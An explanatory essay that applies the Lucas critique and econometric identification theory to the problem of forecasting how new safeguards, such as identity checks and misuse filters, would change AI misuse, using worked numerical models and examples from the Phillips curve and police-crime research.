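# The Lucas critique and AI misuse: why past incident data may not predict the effect of new safeguards

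## The forecasting problem and the ideas it uses

People use AI models to write phishing emails, break into computer networks and run propaganda campaigns, and the record of such misuse has grown while the models have become more capable. Developers and governments try to reduce misuse with safeguards, such as training models to refuse certain requests, banning accounts, checking users' identities and limiting who can use the models. Someone usually has to predict what a new safeguard will achieve. Suppose a developer plans to require proof of identity from anyone who wants its model's help with hacking tools, which security professionals need but criminals also want. The developer has several years of incident records and test scores for every model it released in those years. How much misuse should it expect in the year after the identity check starts?

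The quickest method is to plot incidents against test scores, fit a curve, read off the figure for the next model and subtract an amount for the expected effect of the identity check. Even a curve that fits past data very well may fail once the check starts, because misusers can notice it and change what they do. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who gave its best-known statement in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). A relation fitted to past data can shift when policy changes, because the people whose behavior produced the data respond to the policy.

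### Continuing as before, or changing the rule

The developer might want to know how much misuse to expect next year if it keeps setting safeguards the way it always has, or if it starts setting them in a new way. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

The continuation forecast extends a curve that already reflects the developer's past actions. During the years in the record, the developer patched each model after each embarrassing story, and it probably trained newer models to refuse more. The forecast therefore assumes that the developer will keep reacting as it has, and that misusers will keep reacting to the developer as they have. If both assumptions hold, the forecaster doesn't need to know why the curve has the shape it has. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) suggests this kind of extrapolation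 from past incident trends and points to epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping as fields where forecasters already do it.

The identity check needs a different kind of forecast. If the developer has never demanded proof of identity, its records don't show how misusers respond to such a demand, and fitting the curve more carefully won't supply that information. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, treats forecasting the effects of policies that nobody has yet experienced as a main reason for wanting causal knowledge. To make such a forecast, the analyst needs some idea, from a source other than the curve, of how misusers decide what to do.

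The two are not always easy to tell apart. A developer that retrains its misuse filter every month is, strictly speaking, introducing a new safeguard each time, but misusers have come to expect the retraining. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), a paper on economic forecasting, bases the distinction on whether people see the intervention as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a change that alters their own rules for deciding. An identity check announced on the developer's front page would probably count as the latter, while a quiet tightening of the filter might not, at least until misusers start telling each other about it.

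### The terms

A *misuse incident* is a recorded event in which a person used an AI system to cause or attempt harm. For example, a gang clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of their savings, a newspaper reports it, and an editor adds the report to a database. An *attempt* is one person's effort to cause harm with AI help, whether or not it succeeds or is recorded. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a forged invoice, gets a refusal and gives up has made an attempt that may never appear in any database. The difference matters because safeguards act on attempts, but the developer's curve shows only incidents.

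The size of the gap depends partly on who keeps the records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near harms, whereas the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has led to harm. Sidhu and colleagues list this disagreement among the field's open problems. The database also includes accidents in which nobody intended harm. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025 (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026) and 1,460 by April 2026 (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

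*Capability* means how well a model performs on tests of its ability to do tasks, including the ones a misuser needs. For the developer in the example, a relevant score might be the share of known software flaws the model can exploit in a laboratory exercise.

A *policy rule* is the regular way, written or unwritten, in which developers or governments set safeguards in response to capability, incidents or other conditions. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. This rule ties safeguards to incidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological security, favours a rule tied to capability. Its *People Are Trying to Misuse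 AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) calls for safeguards to scale alongside the technology. A developer that bans accounts after fraud cases is following the same rule each time it bans another, but it changes the rule if it decides to check identities before any fraud has occurred.

Economists call a quantity *endogenous* if the system under study determines it and *exogenous* if something outside the system does. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) illustrates exogeneity with rain during the growing season, which affects the market for a crop but is not affected by it. In AI misuse, attempts and incidents are endogenous. Safeguards are too, wherever a developer tightens them because incidents have risen, though this is easy to forget because the developer chooses them. Analysts usually treat capability as exogenous, because progress in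 training makes AI models better at writing code regardless of what fraudsters do. But Heckman stresses that a variable is external only relative to a particular model of the system. If the developer withholds a hacking skill from its next release because criminals abused the last one, misuse is affecting capability, and it is a mistake to treat capability as exogenous.

A *structural equation* describes one mechanism, or the behaviour of one group, and the analyst means it to go on holding when other parts of the system change. Koopmans distinguished equations of behaviour, institutional rules, technological laws and identities, and all of them have counterparts here:

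- Behaviour: how many people attempt fraud with a model, given their chance of getting useful help from it.
- Institutional rule: how many violations an account may commit before the developer bans it.
- Technological law: how often a filter of a given design catches a request of a given type.
- Identity: every attempt either enters the records or does not, so the two groups must add up to the total.

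An analyst who had all these equations could solve them together, so that each outcome depended only on outside causes. The result is called the *reduced form*. The developer's curve of incidents against capability is meant to be one. It relates the test score directly to the incident count. The steps in between (people deciding to try, filters refusing, staff banning accounts, journalists noticing) affect the curve's shape but do not appear separately. Many economists use the term more loosely, for almost any fitted relation that comes without a theory, which can make a curve sound better founded than it is. Koopmans also pointed out that an analyst can use the structural equations to work out what curve the data should show, but cannot recover the equations from the curve alone. That requires a theory about which causes belong in which equations.

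A relation is *invariant* to a policy change if the change leaves it as it was. A claim of invariance has to name the change, because a relation can be invariant to one change and not to another. For example, the developer's identity check has no obvious bearing on how often a well-written phishing email fools an office worker, so that rate should stay the same when the check begins. A year of security training for the office staff would change it. The number of criminals who bring their hacking work to this developer could well change in the week the identity check begins. The curve depends on both the rate and the number of criminals, so it can shift if either changes.

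### The Phillips curve

The most famous relation to break down in this way linked inflation with unemployment. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study showing that, from 1861 to 1957, wages in the United Kingdom tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists soon drew similar curves for price inflation and unemployment. According to Bryan's *The Great Inflation*, a history written for the US Federal Reserve, American policymakers in the 1960s generally believed that they could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting modestly higher inflation.

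Edmund Phelps in 1967 and Milton Friedman in 1968 warned that the trade-off would not last, because it depended on what people expected. A firm that is used to stable prices, and finds that it can charge more for its goods, may conclude that demand for them has risen, and hire. Once the firm expects all prices to rise every year, it no longer takes an ordinary increase as a sign of higher demand, so it has no reason to hire. The old curve had depended on inflation surprising people, and under a policy of steady inflation they would sooner or later come to expect it.

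Bryan reports that American inflation rose from about 1 percent in 1964 to more than 12 percent in 1974 and roughly 14.5 percent by mid-1980. Unemployment went from 5 percent to more than 7 percent and then to more than 7.5 percent at the same three dates. Both had risen, instead of trading off against each other. Humphrey (1986) writes that the Phillips curve shifted while the authorities tried to move the economy along it.

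Expectations probably don't explain the whole episode. Crude oil prices quadrupled during the embargo that began in 1973, and a second crisis in 1979 tripled the cost of oil. These shocks could raise prices and unemployment together, regardless of how anyone interpreted Phillips's work. The case shows how a relation can break down when policy relies on it, but it is harder to say how much of the damage came from policy and how much from oil.

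*The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) extends the Lucas critique beyond inflation to any statistical model of economic behaviour, and allows that people may change what they do for reasons other than a revised forecast of policy. This broader version fits AI misuse better. A fraudster can switch models because an old prompt stops working and somebody on a forum recommends another model, without forming a view about the developer's future safeguards.

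The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) argues that a more sophisticated model, with more variables and more attention to change over time, would not solve the problem, because the models Lucas criticised were already dynamic. He objected that a policy may invalidate the evidence on which a model is based, and making the model more complex does not fix this.

### Fort Knox

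Nobody has ever robbed Fort Knox, the heavily guarded depository in Kentucky where the United States keeps much of its gold. Would-be robbers know about the guards and stay away because they expect to fail. If the guards left, they would reconsider. An analyst who looked only at the record would find no link between spending on guards and the number of robberies, which has always been zero, and might make the absurd recommendation to save the money. The clean record came about under one policy, so it is little help in predicting what would happen under a different one.

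Suppose a developer screens every conversation for help with biological weapons, and its records show no such incident in two years. That doesn't show whether the screening works. The screening may have prevented incidents, or perhaps nobody with the necessary laboratory skills ever tried, just as the weight of gold bars might put off some thieves regardless of the guards.

Real records raise the same difficulty. Among the misuse cases Anthropic published in September 2026, only one involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. It was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first. Stronger safeguards could explain why there was only one, but so could narrower access, less time in use, or the way the cases were selected. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and did not present them as typical. An analyst who plotted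 these cases against capability could find less misuse among the most capable models, but would be rash to conclude that such models are safe to release without safeguards.

The Fort Knox example involves removing a protection, while the developer wants to add an identity check, so the error may not run in the same direction. If criminals find a way round the check, subtracting from the curve will overestimate how much misuse the check prevents. It could also underestimate this, because having to give a name may deter some people, including people the filters would never have caught.

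### Which behaviour changes

How well records of past misuse can predict the effect of a safeguard that misusers have not yet encountered depends on which behaviour the safeguard changes.

If a filter starts catching a few more of the kinds of requests it already caught, at first only the share of attempts that get through changes. If misusers do not notice, they will keep trying as often and with the same tools, and the old curve, scaled down by the filter's measured improvement, may be good enough for planning. The identity check also changes what people decide to do. Some will give up, some will buy a verified account from somebody else and keep using the same model, and others will switch to an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer watching. People who give up and people who switch models look the same in the developer's records, because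 both disappear from them, even though the safeguard is meant to make criminals stop rather than move elsewhere.

Some safeguards change how much misuse is recorded. A developer that hires more investigators will find fraud it used to miss, so its incident count may rise in a year when fraud on its platform falls.

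## Theory: how a fitted relation mixes several causes

The developer's incident record shows only the net effect of models becoming more capable while the developer tightened safeguards. In the 1940s, economists worked out what an analyst can learn from this kind of record, mostly using examples about prices and quantities. Two equations are enough to apply their argument to misuse.

### Two equations behind one curve

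Let *c* stand for capability, *s* for the strength of safeguards and *m* for the number of misuse incidents in a month. Count each as the rise since the first model in the record, so that all three start at zero. Suppose that misuse follows

m = αc − βs + u

and that the developer sets safeguards by the policy rule

s = γc + δm + v.

In the misuse equation, α is the number of incidents that one more point of capability adds if safeguards don't change, and β is the number that one more unit of safeguards removes. In the rule, γ is how much the developer tightens safeguards for each point of capability, and δ is how much it tightens them for each incident. The last terms, u and v, cover everything else. For example, u would rise if a new kind of fraud became popular, and v would rise if a more cautious head of safety took over.

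Each equation contains the variable that the other one explains, so neither gives the incident count alone. Putting the rule into the misuse equation gives m = αc − β(γc + δm + v) + u. Collecting the terms in m then gives the reduced form:

m = [(α − βγ)c + u − βv] / (1 + βδ)

The slope of the developer's curve is therefore (α − βγ)/(1 + βδ). Two of these four parameters describe misuse and the other two describe the developer's habits.

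Suppose α = 10, β = 4, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The slope is then (10 − 4)/1.2 = 5. One more point of capability directly adds 10 incidents, but the developer responds by raising safeguards by 1.25 units, which removes 5 of them. One unit of that response is due to the more capable model, and the other 0.25 is due to the net increase of five incidents.

As long as the rule stands, 5 is the right number to use for forecasting. If a model that scored 8 came with 40 incidents a month, a model that scores 10 should come with about 50. Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, likewise says that in a study of a fish market, reduced forms may help people predict prices under the current regime but are of less interest to a government considering a new tax.

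If the developer now tightens safeguards twice as much for each point of capability, γ becomes 2 and the slope falls to (10 − 8)/1.2, or about 1.67. The model that scores 10 will then come with about 17 incidents a month, while the old curve still predicts 50. Misusers respond to capability and safeguards as they did before. If the developer instead stopped tightening altogether, the slope would rise to 10 and the old curve would predict only half of the misuse that followed.

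The curve also fits a case in which safeguards do nothing. If α = 5 and β = 0, the slope is again 5, and doubling γ doesn't change it. An analyst who has only the curve can't tell whether the stricter rule will remove two thirds of the incidents or none.

### Relations that survive a change

Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) compares relations like this curve to one found by testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. A tester could find a very accurate relation between the pressure on the throttle and the car's maximum speed, and a driver might need nothing more to hold a given speed. But the relation would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

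Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist, called a relation more *autonomous* if it would hold under a wider range of changes. A relation built by combining several others depends on all of them, so it can't be more autonomous than they are and is usually less so. In the misuse example, the first equation still holds when γ changes, but the curve does not.

Haavelmo also explained why a careful analyst might trust the curve. While policy follows a regular pattern, data tend to look simpler than theory predicts, and a relation with few variables fits them well. The analyst then drops the variables that seem unnecessary, which may be the ones that would have explained a later break in the relation. If capability alone tracked incidents closely for several years, the developer's analyst would have a reasonable statistical case for leaving safeguards out of the relation.

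An earlier paper by Haavelmo, from 1943, showed how to work out the effect of a new policy from a system of equations. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) describes the procedure. Haavelmo took a small model of a national economy and supposed that the government would use its spending to hold income at a chosen level. He altered the one equation that determined income and left the equations for consumption and investment unchanged. Changing γ from 1 to 2 likewise alters the safeguard rule and leaves the misuse equation unchanged. On this approach, β is the effect of a hypothetical experiment in which somebody changes safeguards in isolation, so it has a definite meaning even if no developer has ever done this.

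Much therefore depends on the claim that the misuse equation stays the same. Haavelmo thought that no formal method could establish such a claim, and described the search for autonomous relations as an art that needs intuition and factual knowledge. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, agrees that an analyst cannot tell from a data set which of its features will survive a change to the system, but makes an exception when someone has directly tested the change, because the analyst can then use the observed results to plan similar changes without a theory.

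### Why adding safeguards to the regression does not help

The curve leaves out safeguards, so the natural remedy is to measure and include them. The analyst would regress m on both c and s, choosing the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors, and take the coefficient on s as the effect of safeguards.

Suppose that u and v are independent of each other and of capability, that u has a variance of 100 and that v has a variance of 1. Once the analyst has removed the part of each variable that capability accounts for, what remains of incidents is (u − 4v)/1.2 and what remains of safeguards is (0.05u + v)/1.2. The coefficient on s is the covariance of these two remainders divided by the variance of the second:

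(0.05 × 100 − 4 × 1) / (0.05² × 100 + 1) = 1 / 1.25 = +0.8

The true effect of each unit of safeguards is −4 incidents, but the regression estimates it at almost +1. This happens because a wave of fraud raises incidents and the developer then tightens safeguards, so strong safeguards and high incident counts appear together. This *simultaneity bias* also distorts the coefficient on capability, which is estimated at 4 instead of 10.

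The regression still forecasts well under the old rule. With c at 10 and s at 12.5, it correctly predicts 40 + 10 = 50 incidents. Under the stricter rule, safeguards rise to 20.8 and the regression predicts 57 incidents when the true figure is 17, a larger error than that of the analyst who ignored safeguards.

In a formula given by Imbens, the regression slope is a weighted average of the slopes of two structural equations when their disturbances are uncorrelated. The slope of the misuse equation is −4 incidents per unit of safeguards. The developer tightens safeguards by one unit for every 20 incidents, so the slope of the developer's rule is +20 incidents per unit. The variances give these slopes weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the regression slope is 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 20 = 0.8. If the developer's other reasons for changing safeguards had varied more, the regression slope would have been closer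 to −4.

So the regression can be right. If δ were zero, meaning the developer never reacted to incidents, the coefficient would be exactly −4. A developer that sets its safeguards a year ahead, based only on test scores and its budget, might come close to this. Its analyst would still have to check that nothing else had affected both safeguards and misuse.

Delay can help separate these effects too. If the developer takes three months to respond to a wave of fraud, monthly data may show the wave first and the tightening later, while annual data would merge them. This works only if the wave has passed by the time the new safeguards arrive. Timing was part of an old dispute about these models. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) credits Haavelmo with the first fully clear demonstration that least squares gives biased estimates in interdependent systems. It also describes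 critics in the 1950s and 1960s who doubted that an equation in such a system could describe a response to a stimulus.

In Haavelmo's own example of a misleading relation, prices rise when firms borrow more than households save, and an interest rate above its normal level brings prices down. If banks routinely raise the rate when borrowing exceeds saving, the data will show interest rates and prices rising together. Someone who used that relation to guide policy would wrongly conclude that higher rates cause inflation.

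Criminologists face the same problem when they estimate how police affect crime. More police may reduce crime, but cities also hire police when crime rises. Early studies that followed several places over time tended to find small effects, and a few found that more police were associated with more crime.

Measurement error can be a worse problem than simultaneity. Chalfin and McCrary (2013), in *The Effect of Police on Crime*, argue that errors in the count of police may be the main obstacle for police studies. Heckman describes a 1970 lecture in which the econometrician Robert Basmann redrew Haavelmo's later estimates of consumer spending and marked how far measurement error could have moved each data point. By comparison, correcting for simultaneity shifted the fitted line only slightly. Records of AI misuse, which leave out many attempts, are probably much less accurate than national accounts.

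### Identification

A cleverer regression on the same data might not recover the −4. To show why, the economist Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true demand and supply equations for some good and presents a weighted sum of the two as the demand equation. Any data that satisfy the true equations also satisfy the false one. As long as the prankster respects what the analyst already believes about the equations, such as which way each curve slopes, the analyst can't detect the trick, however many observations they have.

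The prank can be particularly damaging in the misuse example. If the prankster subtracts four times the safeguard rule from the misuse equation, s cancels out, leaving m = 5c plus a disturbance. The prankster can present this as a misuse equation in which safeguards have no effect. The two versions compare as follows once a suitable false safeguard rule is added.

| | Safeguards work | Safeguards do nothing |
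|---|---|---|
| α (incidents added per point of capability) | 10 | 5 |
| β (incidents removed per unit of safeguards) | 4 | 0 |
| γ (tightening per point of capability) | 1 | 1.21 |
| δ (tightening per incident) | 0.05 | 0.0086 |
| Variance of u | 100 | 80.6 |
| Variance of v | 1 | 0.86 |
| Slope of incidents on capability | 5 | 5 |
| Regression coefficient on safeguards | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Slope of incidents after γ rises by 1 | 1.67 | 5 |

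Both versions keep u and v independent and imply the same averages, variances and correlations for all three variables. If the disturbances are normally distributed, no amount of data from the old regime could distinguish the two versions. Yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether to adopt the stricter rule. The Cowles economists would say that the data and the assumptions do not *identify* β, because they are compatible with more than one value of it. To identify β, the analyst has to add an assumption or find a variable not yet in the example.

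### A variable that moves only the safeguards

Koopmans solved this problem in his crop example by using rainfall, which affects how much farmers can supply but not how much people want to buy at a given price. If the prankster mixes some of the supply equation into the demand equation, the result includes rainfall, so the analyst can tell that it isn't the true demand equation. The data can then identify the demand equation, as long as rainfall actually affects supply.

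The misuse equation needs a variable that moves safeguards and affects misuse in no other way. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. Call it *z* and add it to the developer's rule:

s = γc + δm + κz + v

Here κ is the direct effect of z on safeguards, and z must be unrelated to u, v and capability. Solving the two equations again shows what one unit of z does once the feedback has worked itself out. Safeguards change by κ/(1 + βδ), and incidents change by −βκ/(1 + βδ). Dividing the second by the first gives

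[−βκ/(1 + βδ)] / [κ/(1 + βδ)] = −β

The feedback and κ both cancel in the ratio of the change in incidents to the change in safeguards. If κ is 3, one unit of z raises safeguards by 2.5 and lowers incidents by 10, so the ratio is −4. In the version where safeguards do nothing, z would change safeguards but not incidents.

Imbens illustrates the method with records of whiting sold by one dealer at the Fulton fish market in New York on 111 days in 1991 and 1992. In an ordinary regression, a 10 percent higher price goes with about 5 percent lower sales. But buyers and sellers both affect price and quantity, so this figure mixes demand with supply. Storms at sea make fish harder to catch but give buyers no obvious reason to want more or less fish. On stormy days the average logarithm of price was 0.34 higher and that of quantity 0.36 lower. Dividing the quantity difference by the price difference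 gives about −1.1, so a 10 percent price rise would reduce the quantity demanded by about 11 percent, about twice the regression figure. The standard error is 0.46, so the estimate is rather imprecise.

For AI misuse, a technical fault might play the role of the storm. Suppose a faulty update switches off the developer's misuse filter for some users for several days. If the fault affects users more or less at random, the analyst can compare their incidents with those of other users and divide the difference in incidents by the difference in safeguards.

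Such a fault could easily break the rules for an instrument. An attack might overload the filter until it fails, so that misuse was driving z. The fault might also disable the logs that investigators use to find misuse, which would lower the recorded count just when protection was weakest. Suppose it hides two incidents. If it also lowers safeguards directly by 3 units, the ratio is −3.2, which is close to the truth. If it lowers them by only half a unit, the ratio is zero, and the safeguards look useless. A small flaw distorts the ratio much more when the instrument barely moves the safeguards. Faults are also usually short, so a developer might see too few serious incidents during one to learn anything.

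Research on police shows how hard it is to find a good instrument, even with decades of data. Levitt (1995), in *Using Electoral Cycles in Police Hiring to Estimate the Effect of Police*, used elections as an instrument, on the theory that cities hire police faster in election years for reasons unrelated to crime. Levitt estimated that each additional officer eliminated eight to ten serious crimes. McCrary (2002), in a comment with the same title, identified errors, which Levitt conceded. Levitt has also used firefighter hiring as an instrument. *Police, Crime and the Problem of Weak Instruments* later examined whether either instrument was valid.

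The central assumption is also hard to check. Heckman stresses that no data can test an assumption that is only just sufficient for identification, since a different assumption would fit the same data equally well and give a different answer. A second instrument would help somewhat. If a filter fault gave a ratio of −4 and a staff shortage gave −1, at least one of the assumptions behind them must be wrong. Similar ratios would not prove both assumptions right, though, since two faulty instruments can be wrong in the same way.

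The Cowles economists faced this objection early. In 1960 T. C. Liu argued that their equations artificially left out variables, many of which economic theory would include. Leamer complained of "the whimsical way that instrument lists are selected". By the mid-1960s, Heckman writes, many economists considered the Cowles programme an intellectual success but an empirical failure, and simple forecasting models often did better than its large structural ones. A developer with a doubtful instrument might reasonably prefer the simple curve, at least while the developer's rule stays the same.

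### Forecasting a rule that nobody has tried

If the developer finds a good instrument, it can work out most of the rest. In the record, each point of capability goes with 5 more incidents and 1.25 more units of safeguards. With β equal to 4, those safeguards must have removed 5 incidents, so α is 5 + 5 = 10. The developer chooses the new rule, so it knows γ and δ and can calculate the new slope of 1.67 before the rule has been in force for a month.

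Heckman credits Jacob Marschak, a research director of the Cowles Commission, with making the clearest case for using structural parameters in this way. Marschak added that many decisions require knowing only some of these parameters. For example, the developer needs only β to calculate how many incidents one extra unit of safeguards would remove in the misuse equation.

But the forecaster also has to connect the new policy with something that varied in the past. Marschak's example was a tax on a good that had never been taxed. A buyer who pays $1.10 for a pound of fish probably doesn't care whether ten cents of it goes to the government, so past changes in price show how buyers would respond to the tax. The developer's identity check is harder to connect with past data. If s measures how strict the filter is, the forecaster has to decide how large an increase in s would have the same effect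 as requiring a passport scan, and can't work that out from past changes in the filter.

The calculation also kept α and β fixed while the developer changed its rule. These parameters describe what misusers do, and misusers may act differently once they find out about the change.

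## Theory: how misusers' responses change the relation

In his 1976 paper, Lucas explained why parameters that describe people's behaviour may not stay fixed when policy changes.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas began with the large economic models that governments used at the time. In general form, these were

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output and prices, x(t) is the set of outside influences on it, including policies such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. Economists chose the form of F in advance and used past data to estimate θ, a list of fixed numbers such as the share of extra income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they put its future path into x and calculated what would happen to y. In a model of misuse, y could be the monthly number of incidents and x the strength of safeguards, and θ would include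 the number of incidents per month that a one-unit increase in x prevents.

This method works only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses. But θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. How much of a bonus a household spends, for example, depends partly on whether it expects another, so its past spending reflects what it believed under the old policy. An economist who simulates a new policy with the old θ assumes that people's beliefs about policy won't change when the policy does.

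One of the examples in the paper concerns a permanent tax cut. Suppose households estimate their long-run income from their past earnings and spend a fixed share, k, of that estimate. An equation that relates spending to current and past income will fit their behaviour well. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut, households know at once that their long-run income has risen by the full amount, and they raise their spending by k times the cut. In Taylor's (2013) restatement, *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, the fitted equation forecasts an initial rise of only k(1 − dw) times the cut. Here d is the weight that households give to next year's income relative to this year's, and w is the weight they give to each past year relative to the year after it. If k is 0.9, d is 0.95 and w is 0.6, a cut worth $100 a year raises spending by $90 immediately, but the equation forecasts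 about $39. The forecast is too low because the equation reflects how households used to respond to an unexplained rise in income, most of which might not last.

Policy can also change θ by making events harder to interpret. The Phillips curve relied on sellers mistaking general inflation for demand for their own product, and in Lucas's account the size of that mistake depends on policy. If general and product-specific surprises in prices are equally variable, a seller's best guess is that half of an unexpected increase is specific to the product, and output rises accordingly. If erratic policy triples the variance of the general price level, the best guess falls to a quarter. Output then responds half as strongly to a surprise in prices, even though sellers' costs and preferences haven't changed. Similarly, a fraudster whose usual prompt fails may not know whether the filter misfired or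 the developer tightened it. The more often the filter misfires, the less the fraudster can learn about the developer's policy from a single refusal.

Lucas proposed a model with two equations instead:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The first equation is the policy rule. Its parameters, λ, describe how policy responds to the state of the economy, and η(t) covers everything else that moves policy. Changing λ changes x, and it also changes θ, because people adjust their behaviour to the new rule. When the developer in the two-equation example doubled its response to capability, the calculation included the change in x but left out the change in θ. To include both, an analyst must know how θ varies with λ.

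### Why good forecasts are not evidence about policy

Lucas acknowledged that the models he criticized predicted the next few quarters well. If θ were fixed, this success would have been a reason to trust the models on policy too, since small short-run errors would imply small errors in long-run simulations.

But the forecasters did not act as if θ were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, although annual figures from 1929 onwards were easy to get. They often re-estimated their equations, and if recent forecasts had all been too high, they lowered the next one by the average error. Such adjustments explain why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, a leading model of the time, were better than those its published equations gave.

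The economists Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott had described a model in which such habits make sense. In it, θ takes a small random step each period. A forecaster who keeps updating the estimate can predict the next quarter well, because θ won't have moved far by then. Over a longer period the steps add up, and uncertainty about a policy's effects grows without limit. A forecaster can therefore be accurate in the short term and still know almost nothing about what a different policy would do.

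The same goes for an analyst who refits the misuse curve every month. If a new kind of fraud spreads in March, the April curve will reflect it, and the forecast for May may be accurate. But an accurate forecast is not evidence of what effect an identity check would have, and the analyst can't count on having a few months before behaviour changes. Lucas noted that some policies, such as a tax surcharge that everyone knows is temporary, change θ at once.

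Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms, and a footnote credits Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen in particular. He was troubled that economists were still using simulations from these models to argue for sustained inflation.

### A model of misusers' choices

The argument can be applied to misuse with a small model and invented numbers. Suppose that each month 1,000 people consider using AI to commit fraud. Each would gain some amount, b, from a success, and these gains are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that a range of 10 always contains 100 people. Everyone has three options:

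- Use the developer's model, which has safeguards. The attempt succeeds half the time, takes effort worth 6 and costs a further e to get past the safeguards. The payoff is 0.5b − 6 − e.
- Use an open-weight model whose safeguards someone has removed. It is less capable, so the attempt succeeds only 30 percent of the time. The payoff is 0.3b − 6.
- Do nothing, for a payoff of 0.

Each person chooses the option with the highest payoff. When e is 0, the developer's model is worth using for anyone who would gain more than 12. That is 880 people, of whom 440 succeed. When e is 2, the minimum gain rises to 16 and 420 people succeed. When e is 4, it rises to 20 and 400 people succeed. Nobody uses the open-weight model in any of these months, because the developer's model has the higher payoff for everyone who makes an attempt.

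Suppose the developer has tried only these three levels and recorded every success. Its analyst will find that the line 440 − 10e fits the number of successes perfectly.

The developer now plans an identity check that will raise e to 30, and it uses the line to forecast 140 successes. With the check in place, a person would need to gain more than 150 to prefer the developer's model to the open-weight one, and nobody gains more than 100. All 800 people whose gain is above 20 therefore use the open-weight model, and 240 of them succeed. Total successes are higher than the forecast, even though successes with the developer's own model fall to zero. A developer that looked only at its own records would conclude that the check had worked better than expected.

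The two errors start at different points, as the results for other values of e show.

| Cost of getting past safeguards (e) | Forecast from the line | Successes with the developer's model | Successes with the open-weight model | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 | 440 | 0 | 440 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 340 | 250 | 90 | 340 |
| 20 | 240 | 0 | 240 | 240 |
| 30 | 140 | 0 | 240 | 240 |

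The developer's own count departs from the line as soon as e passes 4, but the total stays on it until e reaches 20. Below 4, each extra unit of e makes 20 people give up, and since each had a 50 percent chance of success, there are 10 fewer successes. Between 4 and 20, each extra unit makes 50 people change models, which lowers the chance of success for each of them by 20 percentage points, so there are again 10 fewer successes. The match is exact only because the gains are evenly spread. Above 20, everyone has left the developer's model, so making it harder to misuse doesn't reduce the total any further.

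The misusers' gains, costs and options stay the same throughout. The line fails because it summarizes choices people made when the developer's model was their best option. Ten more years of records with e between 0 and 4 would make the estimate of the line more precise, but would add no information about the open-weight model, because nobody used it.

### Temporary and lasting safeguards

A cautious developer might try the identity check for a month before adopting it. Suppose that switching to the open-weight model has a one-off cost of 16, since people have to rent hardware and learn how to run the model. Suppose also that the developer has announced that the trial will last one month.

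During the trial, a misuser's expected net gain is 0.3b − 22 from using the open-weight model and 0.5b − 36 from staying with the developer's model. Staying is worthwhile for anyone whose b is above 72, and all of these people do better by staying than by switching. So 280 people put up with the check, 140 of them succeed and nobody switches. The line predicted 140 successes, so the trial seems to confirm it.

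The developer then makes the check permanent, and misusers expect it to last at least 12 months. Spread over that time, the switching cost is only 1.33 a month, and the payoff from using the open-weight model is 0.3b − 7.33. About 756 people switch, nobody stays with the developer's model, and there are about 227 successes a month, down from 400 before the check. The check therefore prevents about 173 successes a month, instead of the 260 that the trial suggested.

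Even if the developer had run the trial perfectly and assigned users to the check at random, the trial would still have measured the effect of a check that misusers expected to end in a month. If they had expected the check to last just one month longer, the result would have been different: 533 would have switched and about 160 a month would have succeeded.

Lucas made the same point about a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect assuming that firms expected every change to be permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions, and a temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy now what they would otherwise buy later. Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for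 one would have about 4.5 times the effect. He offered these figures only as orders of magnitude.

Timing could distort a safeguard trial in a similar way. If fraudsters know that the check will end on the 30th, some will wait until the 1st. Misuse would then fall during the trial and rise just after it, and a developer that stopped counting on the 30th would overestimate the check's effect.

A temporary policy can also have a smaller effect than a permanent one. Taylor studied the one-off tax rebates that American households received in 2008, with data from January 2000 to October 2008. Each dollar of rebate was associated with about 5 cents of extra spending at first, or 8 cents after an adjustment for oil prices, and neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Each dollar of other disposable income was associated with about 20 cents of extra spending. To predict the effect of a temporary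 change, a forecaster has to know how people can respond to it as well as how long they expect it to last. A firm can bring a purchase forward to catch a tax credit, for example, while a household can save a rebate.

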